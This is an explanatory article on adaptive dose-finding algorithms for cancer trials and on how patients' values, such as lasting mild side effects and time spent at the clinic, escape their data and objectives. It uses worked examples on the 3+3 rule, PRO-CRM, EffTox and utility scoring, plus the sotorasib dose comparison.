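# Adaptive dose-finding algorithms and unmeasured patient values

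## What a dose-finding algorithm does and what it cannot see

An adaptive dose-finding algorithm uses the results of earlier treatment to choose the next dose. Statisticians developed most of these algorithms for early cancer trials, in which a few dozen seriously ill volunteers take a drug whose right dose nobody yet knows. Related methods adjust a single patient's treatment from one visit to the next. In both settings, somebody has to decide beforehand which results the algorithm will use and which of them count as good. Those results may leave out much of what patients care about, such as being able to work or how many pills they swallow a day.

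### Why a dose is a trade

Raising a dose usually increases both the wanted and the unwanted effects. In its non-binding 2024 guidance for cancer drugs, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines an optimized dosage as one that gives the best balance of benefit and risk, or the desired effect with the least toxicity. "Dosage" there covers the schedule as well as the quantity.

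Investigators testing older chemotherapy looked for the highest dose patients could tolerate, because more drug killed more tumour, few alternatives existed, and patients and doctors accepted severe side effects. Many newer drugs act on one molecular target, and once the drug has saturated that target, a larger dose may add only side effects. Patients also take these drugs for months or years. The FDA warns that seeking the highest tolerable dose can put a needlessly high dose on the label, which patients tolerate badly and then stop taking.

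*On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) describes three phases of drug testing in humans. In phase I, investigators give the drug to people for the first time, study its safety and pick a dose for later trials. In phase II, they enrol larger groups to find out whether the drug works and to confirm that it is safe. In phase III, they compare it with other treatments. Some trials, usually called phase I/II, merge the first two phases and use both benefit and harm to choose the dose. If investigators choose a dose badly in phase I, it tends to stay in use through everything that follows.

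### The basic terms, on one invented drug

Suppose a new cancer tablet comes in three doses with the following true effects. The investigators would not know these numbers and would run the trial to estimate some of them.

| Dose | Chance of dose-limiting toxicity | Chance that the tumour shrinks | Chance of lasting mild diarrhoea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 50 mg | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Middle, 100 mg | 20% | 50% | 35% |
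| High, 200 mg | 34% | 55% | 70% |

A *dose-limiting toxicity* is a side effect that the protocol defines in advance as severe enough to count against raising the dose. Cancer trials grade side effects from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), and dose-limiting toxicities are usually grade 3 or higher. Investigators record, as yes or no, whether each patient has one during a fixed period, commonly the first cycle of treatment.

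The *maximum tolerated dose* is the highest dose whose probability of dose-limiting toxicity does not exceed a chosen target. With a target of 30%, that is the middle dose. Aziz and colleagues instead define it as the dose whose toxicity probability is *closest* to the target. Here that is the high dose, which is four points from 30%, while the middle dose is ten points away. Anyone comparing two designs should check which definition each one uses.

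A *utility* is a number expressing how good an outcome is, so that uncertain outcomes can be compared by their expected value. The simplest version for the tablet gives 1 point for a shrunken tumour and takes away *w* points for a dose-limiting toxicity. The expected utility of a dose is then

chance of shrinkage − *w* × chance of toxicity.

With *w* = 1 the three doses score 0.25, 0.30 and 0.21, and the middle dose wins.

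A *bandit algorithm* chooses repeatedly among options with unknown results, balancing learning about them against using the best one so far. The options are called arms, after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In the invented trial the arms are the three doses. Each new participant takes one, and the investigators learn about that dose from the outcome. The *reward* is a number assigned after each decision, such as the utility of that participant's outcome, and the algorithm is designed to maximise the total. Aziz and colleagues point out that the search for a maximum tolerated dose only partly fits this description, because the best arm is the one nearest a threshold rather than the one with the largest average reward.

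The idea dates to at least 1933, when William R. Thompson proposed a way to allocate two treatments with unknown success rates. The next patient would receive each treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the better one. His motive was ethical. He hoped to save "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment" (quoted in Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, 2026).

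### The 3+3 rule

For decades most phase I cancer trials used no statistical model at all. They followed the 3+3 rule, whose earliest source Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace to a pharmacology course in Brussels in 1972. Three patients take the starting dose, and then:

- if none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients take the next dose up;
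- if two or three have one, escalation stops;
- if exactly one has one, three more patients take the same dose. Escalation continues if none of the new three is affected and stops otherwise.

When escalation stops, investigators commonly take the next dose down as the maximum tolerated dose. In some versions, they first treat more patients at that lower dose, for a total of six.

With the invented tablet, the chance that none of three patients has a toxicity at the middle dose is 0.8³, or 51%. There is another 20% chance that exactly one does and the next three do not, so escalation continues from this dose 71% of the time. Overall, the rule recommends the middle dose in 40% of trials, the low dose in 28% and the high dose in 29%. In the remaining 3%, it stops at the first dose and recommends nothing. The middle dose is the right answer under a 30% ceiling, so the rule fails to recommend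 the right dose in 60% of trials.

Three patients can show little about a dose's true toxicity rate. Jaki and colleagues calculate that when one of three has a toxicity, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. The 3+3 rule also ignores the results at every other dose. Model-based designs fit a curve through all the results so far and use it to choose the next dose. According to figures Jaki and colleagues cite, 55% of participants in Bayesian adaptive designs receive the optimal dose, compared with 35% under 3+3.

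Adaptive designs have only partly replaced the 3+3 rule. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, found that about 74% of phase I cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022 used 3+3, down from 88% in an earlier review. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, cite a later count of industry protocols from 2021 to 2024, in which 3+3 had fallen to 40% and an adaptive competitor, the Bayesian optimal interval design, had reached 32%. The two counts do not measure quite the same thing, because published trials reflect choices that investigators made years earlier, but both show use of 3+3 declining. Bandit and reinforcement learning designs are rare even among newly proposed designs. Riviere and colleagues put them in a mixed category that makes up 4.9% of the 491 new designs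 they reviewed.

A better design of this kind finds the maximum tolerated dose more reliably and gives fewer people the wrong dose. But if its only input is still whether each patient had severe toxicity, it has the same aim as 3+3 and, like 3+3, takes no account of lasting mild diarrhoea.

### Two jobs that share the mathematics

The first job of a dose-finding algorithm is to learn a dose for future patients from the participants in a trial. In this job, each participant supplies one result, and the people who gain most from it come later. Aziz and colleagues describe a conflict between identifying the right dose by the end of the trial and giving it to as many participants as possible along the way.

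The second job is adjusting treatment for one patient over time. The same person now lives with every decision, and today's dose changes what is possible next month. The usual tool is *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that learn from experience how to make a sequence of decisions in which each one affects later states. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out its parts, which look like this for a patient taking the invented tablet:

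- The *state* is what is known about the patient at a visit: current dose, tumour size, blood tests, symptoms.
- The *action* is the decision: raise the dose, hold it, lower it or pause.
- The *reward* is a score for what follows, say points for tumour control minus points for side effects.
- The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, for example "stay at 100 mg, but drop to 50 mg if diarrhoea has lasted a week".

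The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time, usually discounting later rewards a little. Suppose the high dose earns 5 points this month but makes the patient so ill that treatment has to pause next month, which earns 0. The middle dose earns 4 points in each month. If next month's points count for 0.9 of this month's, the high dose totals 5 and the middle dose totals 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6. The algorithm would therefore pick the middle dose, while a method that counted only this month's points would pick the high dose.

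Dose finding and individual care overlap somewhat, since some phase I trials also raise or lower the dose within one participant. But a dose-finding trial collects its own data, a few patients at a time, while a system for individual care often learns first from records of past treatment (offline learning). Yu and colleagues count it as an advantage that reinforcement learning needs no mathematical model of the body, but a person still has to define its reward.

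### What the algorithm is indifferent to

Any of these methods can be described by the data it receives, the objective it maximises and the constraints it must respect. For the invented tablet, the method might use the toxicity and tumour results so far to choose the dose with the highest expected utility among those whose chance of dose-limiting toxicity is at most 30%. It does not use the last column of the table, the chance of lasting diarrhoea. If that chance rose from 35% to 95% at the middle dose and the other columns stayed the same, the scores would still be 0.25, 0.30 and 0.21, and the recommendation would not change.

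The central problem is that anything absent from an algorithm's data, objective and constraints can affect the result only by changing something that is present. If diarrhoea makes patients skip tablets and their tumours then grow, the shrinkage rate falls and so does the score. The score then reflects the diarrhoea's effect on the tumour, but not the diarrhoea itself. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because a thousand more participants would only make the first two columns more precise.

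People can make up for some of what the algorithm misses. Jaki and colleagues describe investigators who weigh the algorithm's final estimates alongside everything else the trial recorded. How well this works depends on what the trial recorded and whether anyone can say how much weight to give it.

### Four ways a patient's values go missing

A hypothetical woman taking a tablet in a dose-finding trial develops, in her fourth month, an exhaustion that keeps her from working. The trial counted toxicities only in the first 28 days, and the decision to raise the dose came soon after, so her exhaustion was never recorded. According to *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, the cumulative toxicities of targeted drugs and immunotherapies extend well beyond the standard window. Statisticians have published over a hundred designs that handle late toxicities, but far fewer that use the patient's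 own account. Riviere and colleagues found four, out of 491, in which patient-reported outcomes (ratings that come from the patient without a clinician's interpretation) help determine the dose. Their search covered mainly statistical journals, so they may have missed designs in clinical ones, though hardly enough to make such designs common.

A trial can record a side effect that its dosing rule gives no weight. For example, a man has grade 2 diarrhoea every day, and a nurse records it at each visit. The dosing rule counts only grade 3 and above, so it scores him as a zero, the same as a participant with no symptoms. More than 80% of the designs that Riviere and colleagues reviewed treat toxicity as a yes or no in this way. The FDA gives persistent grade 1–2 diarrhoea as an example of a side effect that can decide whether a patient stays on a drug.

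Suppose the toxicity is numbness in the fingers, severe enough to count as dose-limiting, and patients disagree about how much it matters. Half would accept a lot of numbness for a better chance against the tumour, and their *w* is 0.2. The other half, including a violinist, dread it, and their *w* is 2. The first group would do best with the high dose, which scores 0.48 against 0.46 for the middle dose, and they would take it even though it breaks the 30% ceiling. The second group would do best with the low dose, which scores 0.20 against 0.10 for the middle dose. An algorithm that uses the average weight, 1.1, recommends the middle dose, which is neither group's first choice. Real designs do not always start from patients' weights. Riviere and colleagues describe one approach in which physicians score each combination of benefit and harm. They also found 66 designs that allow for differences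 between patients, but the differences they list are characteristics such as tumour type, biomarkers, age and earlier treatment.

Patients may not know before treatment how much a side effect will matter to them. Suppose a patient is asked before her first tablet whether she would accept mild diarrhoea to control the tumour, and she says yes. Six months later she plans every trip around toilets and has stopped visiting her grandchildren. Her first answer was honest, but she had no experience to base it on. The FDA notes that persistent symptoms can become hard to tolerate over time, though it does not address how patients' own judgements shift. An algorithm that took its weights from her enrolment interview would still be using her first answer.

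## Choosing which outcomes to record

Investigators have to record exhaustion before anyone can decide how much a month of it should count against a shrinking tumour. The usual safety input is whether a dose-limiting toxicity occurred in the first few weeks. This is a poor summary of a year on a drug, but it is useful because clinicians can determine it within a month, and investigators need a quick answer before they give the next participant a larger dose.

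### What a yes-or-no endpoint discards

Immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour, often cause joint pain, which clinicians commonly rate as grade 1 or 2. Brown, Wages and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Role of Patient-Reported Outcomes for Decision-Making* that the pain can become chronic in about half of the patients who get it. Grade 2 pain limits everyday tasks such as shopping or cooking, but a dose-finding rule that counts only grade 3 or higher excludes it.

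Other toxicities are severe but occur too late. *Statistical methods and data visualisation of patient-reported outcomes* (Alger, Minchom and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of phase I trials of targeted drugs in which 57% of grade 3 and 4 toxicities occurred after the first cycle of treatment.

Treatment also takes up patients' time. Suppose a low dose of some drug requires a monthly blood test and a high dose a weekly one, and each test takes half a day. Over a year, a patient would spend 6 days on tests at the low dose and 26 at the high dose. Investigators don't grade clinic trips as side effects, so the 20 extra days don't appear in the safety data, although investigators could count them from appointment records.

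Some statisticians have tried to get more out of the grades that clinicians already record. Riviere and colleagues found 89 new designs that use a finer measure than yes or no. One option is a total toxicity burden, which multiplies the grade of each side effect by a weight and adds up the results. With every weight set to 1, a man with grade 2 diarrhoea, grade 2 fatigue and grade 1 nausea scores 5, while a yes-or-no rule gives him 0. The score still depends on what the clinician noticed, and unless someone adds duration to it, a side effect that lasts a week counts as much as one of the same grade that lasts a year.

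### Sotorasib: a dose approved first and compared later

Sotorasib is a tablet for lung cancers with the KRAS G12C mutation. In the phase I trial, investigators tried 180, 360, 720 and 960 mg a day and saw no dose-limiting toxicity at any dose, according to *Drugging KRAS*, a review of drugs that target KRAS. The toxicity counts therefore gave no reason to prefer one dose to another. The investigators took the largest into phase II, although *Targeted Therapies for Kirsten Rat Sarcoma (KRAS) G12C* notes that some tumours had responded at every dose.

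In May 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval, which rests on early evidence such as tumour shrinkage and may depend on later confirmation. *KRAS G12C Inhibition in Solid Tumors* reports that all 124 patients in the main supporting trial had taken 960 mg. The FDA required the manufacturer, Amgen, to reassess the dose after approval. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*, a 2025 review, calls this the first such requirement and gives three reasons for it: lower doses might work, 960 mg meant swallowing eight tablets a day, and the gut absorbed so little of the extra drug that patients' exposure was about the same at 180 mg as at 960 mg.

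Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues then randomised 209 patients between two doses (*Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily*, 2024). The last two rows below come from the 2025 review, and the rest come from the trial's report.

| | 960 mg (8 tablets) | 240 mg (2 tablets) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour response | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time to progression or death | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
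| Diarrhoea | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| Nausea | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| Severe toxicity | 35.6% | 19.3% |
| Treatment discontinuation | 12.5% | 9.6% |

Among 100 patients, 960 mg would produce about 8 more tumour responses and 16 more cases of severe toxicity than 240 mg. The difference in response is uncertain. With about 105 patients in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 points in favour of 240 mg to 20 points in favour of 960 mg, and the investigators had not planned a trial large enough for a formal test. Quadrupling the dose raised the amount of drug in the blood only 1.3-fold.

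In *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results*, Amgen argued that 960 mg has the better balance of benefit and risk, citing its higher response rate, longer survival and better results in a separate colorectal cancer trial. Regulators kept the 960 mg dose. Either dose was defensible on these figures, but the comparison came only after doctors had begun prescribing the higher one. Hochmair and colleagues list tumour response, safety, disease control, survival and drug levels as endpoints. None of these is a patient's own rating, so they cannot show how long the extra diarrhoea lasted or how patients felt about taking six more tablets a day.

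### Ways of asking the patient

The US National Cancer Institute developed a questionnaire library called PRO-CTCAE as the patient's counterpart to the CTCAE, the system clinicians use to grade side effects. It holds 124 questions on 78 symptoms, and investigators pick the ones they expect to need. A question asks how often a symptom occurred in the past week, how severe it was at its worst or how much it interfered with daily life. The patient chooses one of five answers, scored 0 to 4. For pain severity, the answers are none, mild, moderate, severe and very severe. Analysts can combine the answers about one symptom into a composite score from 0 to 3.

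These numbers do not mean the same thing as clinicians' grades. Grade 3 nausea in the CTCAE means that a patient cannot eat or drink enough, or needs tube feeding or a hospital bed. A patient can rate her nausea 3, "severe", while still managing meals at home. *Application of the patient-reported outcomes continual reassessment method*, which describes a radiotherapy trial, numbers the answers from 1 to 5, so a 3 means "moderate". Checking the numbering before setting a threshold avoids confusing the two scales.

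Patients may also have symptoms before the first dose. To account for this, Mead-Harvey, Noble and colleagues (2026), in *Illustrative Integration of Patient-Reported Outcomes Version of the Common Terminology Criteria*, record the worst score after treatment starts if it is worse than the starting score, and 0 otherwise. A patient whose diarrhoea score rises from 2 to 4 gets a 4, while one whose score stays at 3 gets a 0.

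Symptoms are only part of what the FDA's *Core Patient-Reported Outcomes in Cancer Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends collecting. This non-binding guidance covers trials meant to show an effect on survival or on the tumour, and it names five core outcomes:

- symptoms of the disease;
- symptoms caused by treatment, for which the agency accepts PRO-CTCAE as one suitable library;
- the overall impact of side effects, which can be a single question with answers from 0 (none) to 3 (severe);
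- physical function, such as the ability to carry out tasks that take effort;
- role function, meaning work, daily activities and leisure.

In the FDA's example schedule, patients report side effects before treatment, weekly through week 8, monthly from month 3 to month 6, and again at months 9 and 12. Over the year, they make 14 of these reports and answer the role-function questions 10 times. The agency advises keeping the list of symptoms short to limit the work for patients, and suggests a free-text question to catch symptoms that nobody anticipated.

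EQ-5D is a general health questionnaire that can be used for any disease. It asks about five things: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems or inability, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. A published table converts each state into a value, usually based on how members of the public judged a sample of the states. A value of 1 means full health, 0 means a state as bad as being dead, and negative values mean states worse than being dead. Investigators decide how often patients complete it, commonly at clinic visits. The questions concern the patient's health *today*, so a form completed just before each infusion can miss a bad week afterward. EQ-5D also doesn't ask about fatigue, so exhaustion lowers the value only if the patient reports it as trouble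 with something else, such as usual activities.

Analysts calculate *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, by multiplying such values by the number of years spent at them. One year at a value of 0.8 and two years at 0.4 both equal 0.8 QALYs. When the value changes, analysts usually average neighbouring measurements. Suppose a patient's value is 0.80 at the start, 0.60 at three months and 0.70 at six. The first quarter-year contributes 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175 and the second 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.1625, for a total of about 0.34 QALYs out of a possible 0.5. Health agencies use QALYs to compare treatments for different diseases. Their drawback for choosing a dose is that a single total doesn't show whether the loss came from pain, diarrhoea or an early death.

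### Equal toxicity, unequal months

Consider an invented drug at two doses. For simplicity, every patient survives the first year and stays on treatment.

| | 40 mg | 80 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Dose-limiting toxicity in the first 28 days | 20% | 20% |
| Patients who develop moderate fatigue | 30% | 60% |
| Average duration in those patients | 2 months | 8 months |
| Months of fatigue per patient treated | 0.6 | 4.8 |

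A rule for finding the highest dose with a toxicity rate of at most 30% would choose 80 mg. It would not account for fatigue, even though there is eight times as much of it per patient.

If the EQ-5D value is 0.80 without fatigue and 0.65 with it, each month of fatigue takes away 0.15 ÷ 12 = 0.0125 QALYs. Over the year, the average patient loses 0.0075 QALYs at 40 mg and 0.06 at 80 mg. The difference, 0.0525, equals about 19 days in full health. To make up for it, 80 mg would have to lengthen life by an average of 24 days lived at a value of 0.80. It might well do so, and whether patients would accept that exchange depends on the weights they give to survival and fatigue. But investigators can address that question only if they have measured fatigue often enough. If it began in month 2 and ended in month 10, investigators who gave out questionnaires only at the start and at month 12 would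 find no difference between the doses.

### Where clinicians and patients disagree

Clinicians under-report symptoms compared with patients, according to *Advancing patient-centric care*, the report of a 2024 expert roundtable. They are most likely to misreport symptoms that are hard to observe, such as fatigue.

Mead-Harvey and colleagues compared clinicians' grades with patients' answers about 24 symptoms for the first four patients in a phase I leukaemia trial. The patients answered before treatment and on days 8, 15 and 22. All four reported at least one symptom as worse than the clinical record suggested. One had no recorded side effect of grade 3 or higher, but gave diarrhoea frequency the maximum score of 4, up from 2 before treatment, and reported severe dry mouth, which the clinicians had not recorded. For another patient, clinicians recorded grade 1 nausea that ended on day 8, but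 the patient's composite score for nausea was 2 that day and then rose to 3.

Four patients are too few to show how common such gaps are. Three of the four had died by the end of the first cycle, so the leukaemia may account for many of their symptoms. *Build Patient-Reported Outcomes Into Cancer Drug Dose Optimization, US FDA Says*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, describes exploratory FDA analyses that provide better evidence that patients' ratings can reflect a drug's effects. For one cancer tablet, patients' reports appeared to reveal the link between drug exposure and toxicity more readily than clinicians' reports did, which would be unlikely if the patients' reports were only noise.

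A gap between the patient's and the clinician's ratings does not prove the clinician wrong. The scales measure somewhat different things, and patients cannot rate laboratory results such as liver enzymes. Patients also have a motive to understate their symptoms, and Brown and colleagues describe participants who were reluctant to report the full severity because they feared the investigators would stop their treatment. Recording both ratings is therefore sensible.

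### How often patients' reports affect the dose

Lai‐Kwon, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in patient‐reported outcome use in early phase dose‐finding oncology trials*, searched a public registry for dose-finding cancer trials that began between 2007 and early 2020. Only 548 of the 10,372 trials (5.3%) listed a patient-reported outcome, though the number was rising.

Trials that collect patients' reports may not use them. Alger and colleagues reviewed 35 papers, published from 2016 to 2022, on dose-finding trials that did analyse patients' reports. Thirty of the papers stated the purpose of the analysis vaguely or not at all. EQ-5D appeared in five papers and PRO-CTCAE in none. Patients' reports entered the dose decision in four trials. In three of those, investigators first found the maximum tolerated dose in the usual way and then checked that patients' quality of life at that dose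 was acceptable. In the fourth, if a patient's questionnaire score worsened by a set amount, this counted as a dose-limiting toxicity and could stop escalation under a 3+3 rule.

Interviews from 2024 and 2025 suggest that little has changed since. The consultancy Tapestry Networks spoke in confidence to more than 30 people from drug companies, trial sites, universities and government agencies for its report *PROs in early-phase oncology trials* (2025). They confirmed that trials collect patient-reported outcomes but don't use them systematically to choose doses. One investigator said that "no one has the skill set or the time to analyze" them unless a drug's registration depends on it.

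Experts support using patients' reports more than trials currently do. In *International consensus driven recommendations* (2026), a panel that had surveyed about a hundred specialists advised investigators to consider these reports when making the final dose recommendation, whatever the trial design. The panel's three core measures were symptoms from treatment, the overall impact of side effects and overall quality of life. The FDA does not include overall quality of life in its own core set. Mead-Harvey and colleagues note that experts still disagree about whether patients' reports should formally determine doses or only inform the discussion.

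### Putting patients' ratings into the dosing rule

A small group of designs does give these ratings a formal role. The best known is PRO-CRM, an extension of a model-based design called the continual reassessment method. Where the original fits one curve of toxicity against dose, PRO-CRM fits two. One describes the chance of a dose-limiting toxicity as clinicians judge it, and the other the chance that a patient's own rating crosses a threshold set in advance. Each has its own target. The next dose is

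the lower of (the dose whose clinician-rated toxicity is closest to its target) and (the dose whose patient-rated toxicity is closest to its target).

*Calibration of Priors for Bayesian Model‐Based Dose‐Finding Trial Designs With Joint Outcomes* (Alger, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses targets of 25% for clinicians and 35% for patients. Suppose these are the current estimates for five doses.

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
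|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician-rated toxicity | 5% | 12% | 24% | 38% | 50% |
| Patient-rated toxicity | 15% | 33% | 48% | 60% | 70% |

The clinicians' ratings point to dose 3 and the patients' to dose 2, so the next participants receive dose 2.

Alger and colleagues show that taking the lower of two doses biases a design towards low doses before anyone has taken the drug. Statisticians often set each curve before a trial so that every dose is equally likely to be the right one. With *M* doses and two independent curves, however, the probability that the *lower* choice is dose *d* is (2(*M* − *d*) + 1) ÷ *M*². For five doses this gives 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%. The investigators may not know about this bias. Statisticians can remove it by setting the two curves together, so that the combined choice starts at 20% for each dose.

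In simulations summarised by Brown and colleagues, PRO-CRM picked the correct dose in 45% to 62% of trials with 18 patients, depending on the scenario, and in 68% to 76% of trials with 40 patients. Both sample sizes are normal for phase I. Brown and colleagues worry that always taking the lower dose can lead investigators to reject a higher dose that is tolerable and more effective. An alternative, U-PRO-CRM, uses a utility curve to trade off the two toxicity rates.

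These designs include the patient's judgement but reduce it to yes or no. If the threshold is "severe", moderate fatigue counts as 0 whether it lasts a week or eight months. To capture the difference between 40 mg and 80 mg in the invented example, investigators would need a longer observation window and a measure that includes duration.

### Missing answers and changing standards

*Using Patient-Reported Outcomes in Dose-Finding Oncology Trials* surveyed 103 people who run such trials, and 69% named missing data as a barrier. Missing answers do the most damage when it is the sickest patients who don't reply. Suppose that, of ten patients on a high dose, six rate their fatigue 1 and four would rate it 3, for a true average of 1.8. If three of the four exhausted patients leave the form blank, the average of the remaining seven is 1.3. On a lower dose, all ten patients answer, eight rating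 their fatigue 1 and two rating it 3. Their average is 1.4, so the higher dose looks slightly better even though it is more exhausting.

Preventing missing answers works better than trying to correct for them later. The FDA recommends reminders, electronic forms that patients can complete away from the clinic, and a final questionnaire when someone leaves the trial early. It also asks investigators to record why each answer is missing. If the reason is "too ill", analysts can fill the gap with a bad score and see how the result changes. Putting a 3 in each of the three blanks restores the average of 1.8. The true scores remain unknown, but this test shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing answers.

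Adaptation to illness is harder to deal with. A patient who rates her fatigue 3 in the second month may rate the same fatigue 2 in the eighth, because she no longer expects to walk to the shops. Researchers call this change in a person's internal standard *response shift*. It can make a harsh dose look milder over time. But some of the improvement may be real, because a person who has rearranged her life around a symptom may suffer less from it. An analyst who corrected for the whole change would override her own judgment of how much the symptom bothers her.

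Questions about concrete activities help, because a patient's expectations affect how bad she feels more than whether she can climb a flight of stairs. If her fatigue score improves but she still cannot climb the stairs, her standard for rating fatigue has probably changed. That is a good reason to follow the FDA's advice and measure physical function separately from symptoms. Randomising patients between doses also helps, because both groups adapt to their symptoms. But the group with worse symptoms has more to adapt to, so the measured difference between the doses may still be smaller than the real one.

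### Small cohorts and industry's doubts

Tapestry Networks' interviewees objected that early trials enrol small, mixed groups of patients and have no control arm. When three of four patients report severe diarrhoea, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 99%, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of it the drug caused. But clinicians' toxicity counts have the same weakness, and investigators routinely base escalation decisions on them. In a cohort of three or four, it makes more sense to read each patient's reports than to test averages. Formal comparisons can wait for the later stage, when investigators randomise larger groups between two or three doses. The interviewees were also more comfortable with patient-reported data at that stage than during the first escalation.

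Companies also worry that a drug tested with detailed questionnaires may look more toxic than a competitor tested without them, just because its developer asked. One site investigator called that fear legitimate and said the FDA should assure companies that it would not hold the extra reports against them. Interviewees also complained that nobody had shown how patients' reports had improved a dosing decision. Companies that might have such examples have competitive reasons not to publish them.

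Later trials show that asking patients can also help a drug. *Optimising patient centred drug development to realise impact* (Calvert, Kamudoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two kidney cancer drugs, pazopanib and sunitinib. Pazopanib was no worse at controlling the disease, and patients reported tolerating it better. Their reports also gave a more detailed picture of fatigue and of soreness in the mouth, hands and feet than the summary toxicity data did. In an ovarian cancer trial, adding bevacizumab slightly delayed progression, but patients reported a worse quality of life after about a year than those on standard treatment. Both trials compared drugs rather than doses, so neither is the dosing example that the interviewees wanted.

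## Weighing benefit against harm in one score

A dosing algorithm that uses both benefit and harm needs a rule for combining them. Most designs of this kind record, as yes or no for each participant, whether the drug worked and whether a dose-limiting toxicity occurred. In cancer trials, "worked" usually means that the disease responded. Statisticians can estimate the chance of each result at every dose, but somebody has to make a value judgement about how much extra toxicity a given gain in benefit is worth, and put a number on it before the trial starts.

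In a hypothetical example, dose A benefits 40% of patients and causes toxicity in 10%, while dose B benefits 60% and causes toxicity in 35%. Neither is better on both counts, so the choice depends on how the algorithm weighs benefit against toxicity.

### EffTox and its contours

EffTox, which the statisticians Peter Thall and John Cook published in 2004, ranks doses using curves called contours. On a chart with the chance of benefit along the bottom and the chance of toxicity up the side, the ideal dose would sit in the bottom right corner, where benefit is certain and toxicity impossible. Each contour joins combinations that count as equally desirable, and doses on contours nearer that corner rank higher.

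To draw the contours, investigators choose three equally desirable points. Brock, Billingham and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial*, describe doing this for ponatinib, a leukaemia drug they were adding to chemotherapy for patients whose chronic leukaemia had turned acute. Their points were 40% benefit with no toxicity, 50% benefit with 40% toxicity, and certain benefit with 70% toxicity. A dose with chance of benefit *E* and chance of toxicity *T* then scores

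1 − [((1 − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*₀))ᵖ + (*T* ÷ *T*₀)ᵖ]^(1/p).

Here *E*₀ is the benefit required if toxicity were impossible (0.40), *T*₀ is the toxicity allowed if benefit were certain (0.70), and *p* controls how much the contours bend. The software sets *p* to 2.07 so that the curve passes through the third point. The ideal corner scores 1 and the three chosen points score 0. Dose A scores −0.01 and dose B scores 0.18, so B ranks higher.

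Where a contour is nearly flat, even a large gain in benefit makes up for only a small rise in toxicity, so the algorithm may keep recommending a low dose without ever trying a higher one that would be better. Brock and colleagues point out that the worked example in the original EffTox paper had this fault. They report Thall's advice to choose three points that give a reasonably steep contour, and not to ask clinicians which points they find equally good. Trials designed this way find good doses more often, but the contour is then a technical setting and no longer reflects anyone's judgement of benefit and harm.

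Two doses can also have almost the same score, especially early in a trial. Brock and colleagues considered a hypothetical first group of three patients, in which one benefited, one had a toxicity and one had neither. The software approximates a difficult calculation, and on these data it recommended 30 mg on some runs and 45 mg on others. The investigators decided to repeat the calculation at each dose decision and to refer close results to the trial's steering committee. According to *Early phase clinical trials in oncology*, Matchpoint enrolled 17 patients and recommended the starting dose of 30 mg a day.

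### A value for each of four outcomes

Another way to score doses is to give a utility to each outcome a patient can have: benefit alone, benefit with toxicity, neither, or toxicity alone. Sokolova and colleagues describe clinicians as choosing these utilities. Benefit alone is fixed at 1 and toxicity alone at 0, which leaves two numbers to choose. Suppose that benefit with toxicity is worth 0.5 and neither is worth 0.3.

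| Outcome | Utility | Chance at dose A | Chance at dose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit alone | 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Benefit with toxicity | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity alone | 0 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The chances assume that benefit and toxicity are independent, so that benefit alone at dose A has a chance of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The expected utility of a dose is each utility multiplied by its chance, added up. If *b* is the utility of benefit with toxicity and *n* the utility of neither, this is

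*E*(1 − *T*) + *b* × *E* × *T* + *n* × (1 − *E*)(1 − *T*).

Dose A scores 0.36 + 0.02 + 0.162 = 0.542. Dose B scores 0.39 + 0.105 + 0.078 = 0.573, so B wins.

If the clinician had valued benefit with toxicity at 0.2 instead of 0.5, dose A would score 0.530 and dose B 0.510, so A would be the better choice even though the drug is the same. The choice changes from A to B when *b* rises above about 0.32.

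A value of 0.5 means that getting both benefit and toxicity for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between benefit alone and toxicity alone. A value of 0.2 means it is only as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of benefit alone and an 80% chance of toxicity alone. Few people could say with confidence whether their own break-even chance is 30% or 35%, but 30% leads to dose A and 35% leads to dose B.

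The utility of having neither response nor toxicity, *n*, can also determine which dose scores higher. With *b* at 0.5, dose A scores higher when *n* is above about 0.41. A patient with a slow-growing cancer might well rate this outcome that highly, but a patient with acute leukaemia might not, because it could mean an early death.

Some choices do not depend on these answers. If dose B caused toxicity in only 15% of patients, it would score higher than dose A at every value of *b* from 0 to 1. Investigators can check whether their choice depends on the answers by recalculating the scores over the range reasonable people might give. If the recommended dose changes within that range, the choice depends on the elicited number, and the investigators should report the value at which the recommendation changes.

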